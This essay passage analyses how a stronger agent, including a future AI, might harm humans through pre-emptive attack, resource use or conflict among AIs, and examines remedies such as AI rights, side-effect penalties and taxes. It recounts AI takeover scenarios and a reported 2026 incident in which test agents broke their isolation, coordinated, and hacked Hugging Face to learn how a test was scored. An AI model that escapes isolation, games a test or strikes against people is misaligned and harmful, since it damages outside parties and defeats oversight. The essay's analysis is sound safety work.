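The advantage of striking first may be big enough to rule out every stable deal. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if B did, and that each side would lose a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over by going to war. A will keep the peace only for a share of more than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B wins 60% of the time if it attacks first, so it wants more than 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, and there is only 1 to divide. But Fearon doubts that this extreme case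 explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they didn't reason this way.

He considers shifts in power over time more important. For example, two sides might divide something worth 1 every year and value each year's share at nine-tenths of the previous year's, which makes the whole future worth 10. The winner of a war would keep everything for good. The rising side would have a 30% chance of winning this year but a 90% chance in any later year, and each side would lose 0.5 from fighting, whether or not it won.

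If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5. If it waits, the rising side can offer it at most all of this year's share, worth 1. From next year, the declining side could expect only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 from a war, so the rising side will leave it just enough to match that, or 0.05 a year. Those later shares are worth 0.45 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.45, which is less than 6.5, so the declining side attacks.

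A deal that gave the declining side 0.68 every year would suit them both. It would be worth 6.8 to the declining side, and 3.2 to the rising side, which could expect only 2.5 from a war now. But next year the rising side would do better to break the deal and demand 0.95, and they both know it. In general, Fearon shows that the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is how much next year counts compared with this year, p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.005.

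Political scientists call an attack of this kind preventive, and keep "pre-emptive" for cases like the gunslingers'. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in both, and both are pre-emption in the broad sense used here. Fearon stresses that the declining side in his model fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not an attack. Because it fears for its future share of a limited good, resource competition can cause harm years before anybody runs short.

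Goldstein applies this to AI. People are the declining side because they can expect AIs to become much more powerful, so they may attack while they still have a chance. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. He thinks an off switch would be especially hard to bargain over, because accepting one immediately makes the AI less powerful and so less able to hold people to their side of the deal.

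People would also find it hard to give an AI the promise it would want. To remove the danger Soares describes, they would have to guarantee that nobody would ever build a rival AI, and no government could promise that for eight billion people and their descendants.

Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. If he is right, a war between people and AIs requires roughly equal power. But a much stronger agent may still act pre-emptively against a weaker one, as people do when they remove a hornets' nest to avoid being stung.

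### When the victim is useful

Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." The first half of the remark describes indifference, but the second describes use of the victim. Unlike the ants in Hawking's example, whose bodies were of no use to the engineer, the AI's victims are not bystanders, because it has a use for their bodies.

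All living humans together weigh about 500 billion kilograms, roughly one part in 12 trillion of the Earth's mass. An AI that could mine the whole planet would therefore have very little reason to kill people for the atoms in their bodies.

An agent may also protect what it uses, as a shepherd protects sheep from wolves. But a protected animal doesn't always have a good life. There are more than 20 billion chickens, far more than any other bird, and few people would want to live as one. Protection may also be temporary. Soares says that people keep cows partly because they can't yet take a cow apart and turn it into something more useful, and that the number of cows might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He thinks people would likewise become less useful alive as the capability gap widened. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart instead of trading with them, as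 soon as it can make a better trading partner from the same atoms.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a case of use that did not involve anyone's body. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Many of the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

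OpenAI let outside investigators examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research non-profit METR, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. They used Hugging Face as a means to a better score, and would presumably have left it alone if they had already understood the scoring. The company was not their rival, since it wanted nothing that they wanted. It was not a bystander like the ants either, because the agents broke in for what they hoped to learn there.

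The agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also treated themselves as expendable by taking part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might produce information for the group. An agent can therefore use something as a means without despising it or regarding it as an outsider. The agents only had to be good enough at one thing to get into one company's systems, not far more capable than people in general.

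This account of the models' motives is provisional. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

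### How one kind of harm leads to another

A harm that begins as a side effect may become deliberate if the victims resist. In parts of India and Sri Lanka, farmers have cleared forest where elephants used to feed. Hungry elephants then raid the crops and sometimes kill people, and some farmers shoot, poison or electrocute the elephants. The farmers may not have considered the elephants when they cleared the forest, but once the elephants raid their crops, the farmers have a reason to kill them.

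The earlier example of a building site can show when resistance helps the victim and when it makes matters worse. A's project is worth 2 on the site where B lives and 1.9 on an empty one, and A gives B no weight. If B does nothing, A builds on B's site. Now suppose B can disrupt the work badly enough to cost A a whole unit. A has three options:

| What A does | What A gets |
|---|---|
| Builds on B's site and puts up with the disruption | 1 |
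| Builds on the empty site | 1.9 |
| Removes B, then builds on its site | 2 − k |

As before, k is what A gives up by removing B. If k is 0.5, removing B leaves A with only 1.5, so A moves to the empty site and B's resistance saves it. If k is 0.05, A gets 1.95 by removing B, so B ends up worse off than if it had kept quiet, assuming it could have survived the building work. The outcome changes where k equals what A gives up by sparing B, which is 0.1 here. A wider capability gap usually lowers k, so resistance that once protected a weak party may later endanger it.

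Even if B has not resisted, A may expect it to want to hit back for harm A has done or plans to do, and may act before B does. Using a victim leads to the same kind of fear. In 1820, Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ears, because he thought slaveholders could neither hold on nor safely let go. Totschnig similarly argues that the search for ways to control an AI could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, if the AI comes to see people as a threat to its existence.

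Escalation is not inevitable. The victims may be unable to resist, as the Xerces blue was, or A may find it cheaper to pay them off. But the possibility is a reason not to treat "incidental" as a permanent description of a harm. Critch and Tsimerman's story of a machine economy includes the same sequence. The machines starve people unintentionally, then kill those who protest violently.

### Bystanders to a contest between strong agents

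A strong agent can also harm one party because it fears another. Fearon says German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russian military power would keep growing. One of the first countries their army invaded was Belgium, which had no part in the quarrel. Germany planned to defeat Russia's ally France first, and the best route into France ran through Belgium. Belgium was far too weak to be Germany's rival, but it was in the way of a fight between near-equals.

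Christiano considers fighting among powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after AIs take over. To win, the AIs may have to develop as fast as possible or seize resources from people. He ranks two other causes above pure indifference. Weak AIs might kill many people during the takeover itself, for example to carry out a threat. AIs might also have preferences, about something other than resources, that leave no room for human survival.

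Conflict matters so much in Christiano's ranking because it greatly increases what an AI would give up by sparing people. He estimates that an AI with no rivals would give up at most about a billionth of its resources by keeping people alive. Suppose instead that two AIs are evenly matched and the winner will take nearly everything. If one of them slows down for a month to keep the Earth livable, its chance of winning might fall from 50% to 40%. It would then be giving up a tenth of all it could hope to gain, a hundred million times as much as a billionth. A slight concern for people could easily be enough to make an AI spare them in the first case, but not in the second. The AIs might both prefer to slow down together, but like the gunslingers, neither could rely on the other to do it.

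This complicates the no-rivalry argument. If AIs are interested mainly in one another, as Schmidhuber expects, then by his own reasoning the most dangerous conflicts will be between AIs. People's safety would then depend on the gap between the strongest AIs as well as the gap between AIs and people.

People could become bystanders before any superintelligent AI exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them builds a superintelligence. The commitment problem is the same as before, but both sides and their neighbours are human.

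Christiano says he hasn't thought much about these probabilities, so his ranking is a guess. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, conflict among AIs would matter less and the winner's attitude to people would matter more.

Peace between the AIs might not help people either. One commenter on Soares' post points out that several AIs could agree to divide everything among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland in much the same way, in three stages between 1772 and 1795, without going to war with one another over it.

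## What would prevent harm by each route?

Stopping a status rival requires removing its desire for status. A resource competitor can keep its desires but needs a reason to leave part of the resource alone, and an indifferent agent needs a reason to consider damage that doesn't affect it. A developer or government could fully solve one of these problems without reducing the other two dangers.

### Removing the wish to be ahead

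A status rival's payoff is x_A + s(x_A − x_B), so preventing harm by this route means reducing s, the weight it puts on being ahead, to zero. Developers could try to keep s at zero from the start by rewarding a system for what it achieves and not for beating others. A program that learns only from two-player games such as chess can do well only when its opponent does badly. If its training also includes tasks where both sides can succeed or both can fail, wanting the opponent to lose will sometimes lower its own score, and training will tend to weaken that desire. Developers could also offer a finished system the chance to destroy somebody else's goods at a small loss to itself, and retrain it if it accepts. But a system that has learned what its testers hope to see may refuse their offer and accept a similar one later.

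Suppose the training works and A's s falls from 0.5 to 0, so that A is indifferent to B instead of a status rival. A no longer spends its own resources to destroy B's goods, but it still spends them to take those goods for itself, and it still carries out a project that harms B.

This remedy doesn't require the stronger party to like the weaker one or keep promises to it. It can also keep working as the gap in power grows, because an agent with no interest in its rank can become far more powerful without starting to care about rank, unless later training makes it care.

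Training could also push s below zero, so that A dislikes being ahead. At s = −0.5, A's payoff is 0.5x_A + 0.5x_B, so it values B's goods as much as its own. A much smaller negative value can protect B from incidental harm. In the earlier choice between B's site, worth 2 to A, and an empty one worth 1.9, A picks the empty site once s is below about −0.024. But a developer who checks only for envy has no reason to push s below zero, because every sign of envy disappears at zero.

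### Dividing what both sides want

Property rights can end resource competition without changing what either side wants, as long as each keeps to its own share. In the competition equations, the weak species died out when the strong one grew to 3,000. Limiting the strong species to 1,500 would let the weak one survive at a population of 25. But the strong species would need a reason to stay at half the size it could reach.

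Neighbours usually respect a boundary because a court will enforce it, but a much stronger party may also control the court. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, now mostly in South Dakota, for the Sioux. The boundary lasted only while the United States had little use for the land. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the hills back.

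### Salib and Goldstein's game

A law professor and a philosopher have looked for an arrangement that the stronger side would keep to out of self-interest. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model people and AIs as two players who each want only to achieve their own goals. They have in mind AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. The AI's payoff comes first:

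| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If they attack it, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

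An attack here is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. Salib and Goldstein expect such attacks because an AI's owner wants the AI's computers to serve the owner's goals, while the AI wants to use them for its own. Neither player gains from the other's lower standing, so removing status-seeking from the AI would not change the numbers in the table.

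In the model, a law against deleting AIs can prevent conflict, but the peace is fragile. Under the law, when humans exploit an AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack brings only 3,999 to share, instead of 5,000, humans can't both give the AI more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep making a sacrifice they could end at any time.

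Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the losing side could not take the winner to court. But people and AIs could make ordinary bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, and courts could enforce those. In the model, each bargain brings both sides 3 units. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends the game, while bargains can be repeated. After 1,667 bargains, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

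These sums leave out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than present ones. Extra rounds can't always make up for discounting, although Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that cooperation needed more rounds. If each bargain counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of bargains worth 3 each adds up to 3/(1 − δ), and no number of rounds can raise the total above that. It exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, each side would have to value next year's trade at more than about 80% of this year's. Bigger or more frequent bargains would relax this condition, but an AI that expected its owner to replace it within months might still prefer to attack.

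Patience doesn't guarantee peace either. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it then gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that both peace and war are stable outcomes of their game. They think giving AIs rights would help the two sides settle on peace, partly by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Evidence from human trade suggests that trade can reduce conflict. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In an experiment with Israeli voters, those who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns people, who are much closer to one another in ability than a superintelligent AI would be to them.

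One of their own historical examples shows how the restraint can fail. The Portuguese Inquisition took all the property of its victims, who included many rich merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and the country's trade suffered. But the inquisitors kept what they seized, and the king could do little to stop them. The gains from trade restrain only those who receive them, so a model with a single player called "AIs" leaves out the case where one AI profits from robbing people while the other AIs lose their customers.

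### What can the weaker party sell?

Trade also stops when the weaker party has nothing to offer. But it doesn't have to be better than the stronger party at anything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns, because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one.

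An AI can copy itself, so it may never be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Every chip it used to steer a repair robot would be one fewer for finding primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI might pay them to look after its machines instead. A more capable AI would find more primes with each chip, so it would have even more reason to hire people. Their argument contradicts the idea that a wide gap in ability must make the weaker party useless.

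The outcome changes if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a robot can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, the AI loses at least 1.4 kilowatt-hours a day by keeping that person alive to do it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would prefer to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that trade would not restrain an AI that could win a war while losing almost nothing and do all its own work. To delay the arrival of an AI that powerful, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings secret.

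People who expect a superintelligent AI to have no use for humans sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) agrees that we don't, but argues that this isn't because ants have nothing to offer us. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops, look for leaks inside walls and dig tunnels for new pipes. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which she prices at $3 in sugar, and she guesses that they would work for $5. From how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to keep a small cafeteria floor clean, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

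We can't take this work from ants by force, since killing them gets us only their dirt and a few mouthfuls of food. According to Grace, we don't trade for it because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. If ants could understand even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they would live and we would save the trouble of killing them. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent them from trading with us.

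Grace is right that being weak doesn't make an agent useless, but her argument is weaker on what people could sell. Ants can get into places we can't, but she concedes that there may eventually be nothing people can do that AIs can't. She even suggests that an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. People could still make a deal like hers over the kitchen, because they can always offer to get out of the way, but that offer is worth something only to an agent that would otherwise have to work to remove them.

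Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace. He argues that an AI would take people apart once it could make a better trading partner or, as he adds in a footnote, a drone that works without payment. This is a serious problem for the argument from comparative advantage. Alice hires Betty because Betty is there anyway and Alice can't turn her into a machine that does tax returns for free. If she could, Betty's advantage over Alice would no longer matter, because Betty would have to be worth more than the machine.

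AIs can't replace people yet. Yudkowsky has compared losing to a very powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. A post from AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably be killing itself too. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it by working beside other engineers, so even robots with perfect hands would lack it.

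The AI could practise first, but the post argues that people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would detect that it was lying about its goals. One commenter complains that the author never tries to solve the problem as the AI would, and so overlooks partial solutions. The complaint seems fair, but partial solutions also take time, and an AI with long-term plans has a strong reason to keep the supply chain running until it has those solutions.

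An AI that depends on people has a reason not to harm them, whatever its motive. Even a spiteful AI may not want to lose the electricity they supply. But this protects only the people the AI needs, and the AI could keep them at work by force. The AI also has to know what it depends on. Mao ordered the killing of sparrows without recognising that harvests depended on them to eat insects. As the AI becomes more capable relative to people, it gets better at recognising its dependence on them, but also at ending it.

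### Taxes and side-effect penalties

Trade can sometimes prevent incidental harm as well. If A would lose only 0.1 by building on the empty site, and B would lose 4 if A built on B's, B could pay A 1 unit to build on the empty site instead, and both would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase described such bargains in 1960. But the ants in Hawking's valley had nothing to pay the engineer with, and B can pay only if A doesn't simply take the money. A could also start planning harmful projects to collect payments for dropping them.

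Another way is to make A pay for the damage. A spares B only if w × H, the weight it gives B times the harm, is greater than what A gives up by sparing B. If w is zero, a government can use a tax in place of that weight, as the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. Suppose the government charges A 1 unit for every unit that B loses. Building on B's site is then worth 2 − 4 = −2 to A, so A builds on the empty site, which is worth 1.9. Even a small charge can work where A gives up little by sparing B. In 2002, Ireland put a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, many of which had ended up as litter, and their use fell by more than 90%.

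Outside enforcement, such as a tax on damage, can deal with all three routes at once because it doesn't depend on the motive. The same charge would stop a status rival from burning B's goods, since the rival would lose 5 units to destroy 4. But somebody has to measure the harm and collect the tax, and enforcement fails if the agent grows strong enough to hide the harm or refuse to pay.

AI researchers have tried to build a penalty for incidental harm into the agent. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed *relative reachability*, a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase incurs the penalty because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact.

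The comparison with doing nothing is important. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If an agent is penalized for any change from the starting state, it has a reason to take the sushi off the belt so that the customer can't eat it. That reason disappears if the penalty instead compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

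A year later, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a task and also a list of test goals, which it never has to pursue. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it *could* pursue them. In a simple form, the score for an action a is

R(a) − λ × average of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

where R is the reward for the task, Q_i is how well the agent could achieve test goal i afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

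Suppose there are two test goals, drawing water from the well on B's site and picking fruit from the orchard next to it, and that A could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Building on B's site would ruin the well and lower the fruit score to 4, so the changes are 10 and 6, an average of 8. Building on the empty site would block a path to the well and lower the water score to 9, an average change of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, B's site scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the empty site scores 1.9 − 0.05 = 1.85. A therefore builds on the empty site. If λ were above 3.8, both projects would score less than zero and A would do nothing.

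The formula has no term for B, who is safe only because the building would spoil things that A might have wanted. If the test goals had been about collecting sand, the penalty might not have protected the village. The method also helps with resource competition, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses and so discourages A from piling up energy and tools.

A fixed penalty can fail as A becomes more capable. If a better design makes the two sites worth 20 and 19, B's site scores 19.2 after the penalty and the empty one 18.95, so A builds on B's site again. The designer would have to raise λ each time A improved. A clever agent might also get round the penalty by building a second machine to do the damage, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020. The formula measures only the agent's own abilities, which it could keep at the required level.

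In the same year, Turner and colleagues made the method work in SafeLife, a more complex game in which careless agents destroy patterns of living cells. In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues changed what the agent has to preserve, so that it considers how its actions affect what *others* can do later. This is closer to protecting B, but the agent must know who the others are and what they may want.

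Little of this work seems to have carried over to the language-model agents in use in 2026. Their developers mostly rely on training them to be careful, having them ask permission before drastic steps, and limiting what they can access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes recognised an action as transgressive while taking it, which suggests that teaching an agent to recognise damage is easier than making it give that damage enough weight.

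### The fish and the dam

A government can also forbid a kind of damage outright. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are not likely to wipe out a listed species. A few months before it passed, the zoologist David Etnier had found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. Downstream, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam, whose reservoir would cover the only place where anyone had seen the fish. The case was much like Hawking's anthill in that the TVA had no hostility toward the fish, which it had never heard of, but here lawyers acted to protect the fish.

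In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the dam, although it was almost finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Under the decision rule, the Act gave the fish more weight than any cost of sparing it.

The fish kept this protection for about fifteen months. Congress first created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One of its members, the economist Charles Schultze, said that the dam was 95% complete and still not worth finishing. The dam's supporters then added an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed the bill in September, and the TVA closed the gates in November.

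The snail darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found others elsewhere, and the government took the species off its list in 2022. In 2025, another group of biologists concluded that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter rather than a separate species.

Tellico was unusual. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li (2015) examined more than 88,000 consultations between agencies and the US Fish and Wildlife Service about projects' effects on listed species, and found none that had stopped a project or changed it extensively. Perhaps sparing a species usually takes only a small adjustment, or perhaps officials avoid asking for large ones. The Act still makes agencies check what lives on the site, which an indifferent builder would not do. But it depends on people who care about wildlife and have some power over the builders, and the snail darter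 couldn't object when Congress changed the law. If AIs were far more powerful than people, a similar law to protect us would need defenders among the AIs.

### Would sincere concern be enough?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that even a stronger agent that wants to serve a weaker one might struggle to find a result the weaker one would consider satisfactory. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of the humans who serve them.

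In one scenario, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do because they have studied only the tasks the ants gave them. In another, humans are free to act as they like and take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters beside the colonies to spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants can't object to the farms because they have no concept of a farm.

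Restricting the humans prevents this but creates other problems. Humans allowed only to give information can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. Humans allowed to act only in ways that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. If the humans treat the anthill as sacred but may change anything else, they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to its safety, and the ants never learn that they might have lived on those planets too. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light.

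Conitzer mostly describes benefits that the ants miss, which is different from suffering harm. The fungus would have killed ants whether or not humans existed. The anteater farms are the clear case of humans making the ants' lives worse, and the rule against unrecognisable actions would prevent those farms. The humans who guard the sacred anthill also keep the ants safe from disease, volcanoes and meteorites. A party that wanted only to survive might gladly accept that arrangement, and Conitzer allows that some people would.

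His argument is more troubling for remedies that depend on measuring damage. A tax or a side-effect penalty needs a list of what counts as harm, and the weaker party can list only what it understands. People could tell an AI to protect their air and water, just as ants, if they could talk to us, might ask us to protect their nests. But the AI might have options people hadn't thought of, whose effects they hadn't known to forbid.

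This difficulty grows with the gap between the agents. Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligent AI have a smaller gap in mind, such as an AI that understands each subject about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. With effort and some help, people could still follow what such an AI proposed and object to it. If the gap were as wide as the one between humans and ants, humans would have to rely on the AI to recognise the harm on their behalf and to care about it without being told.
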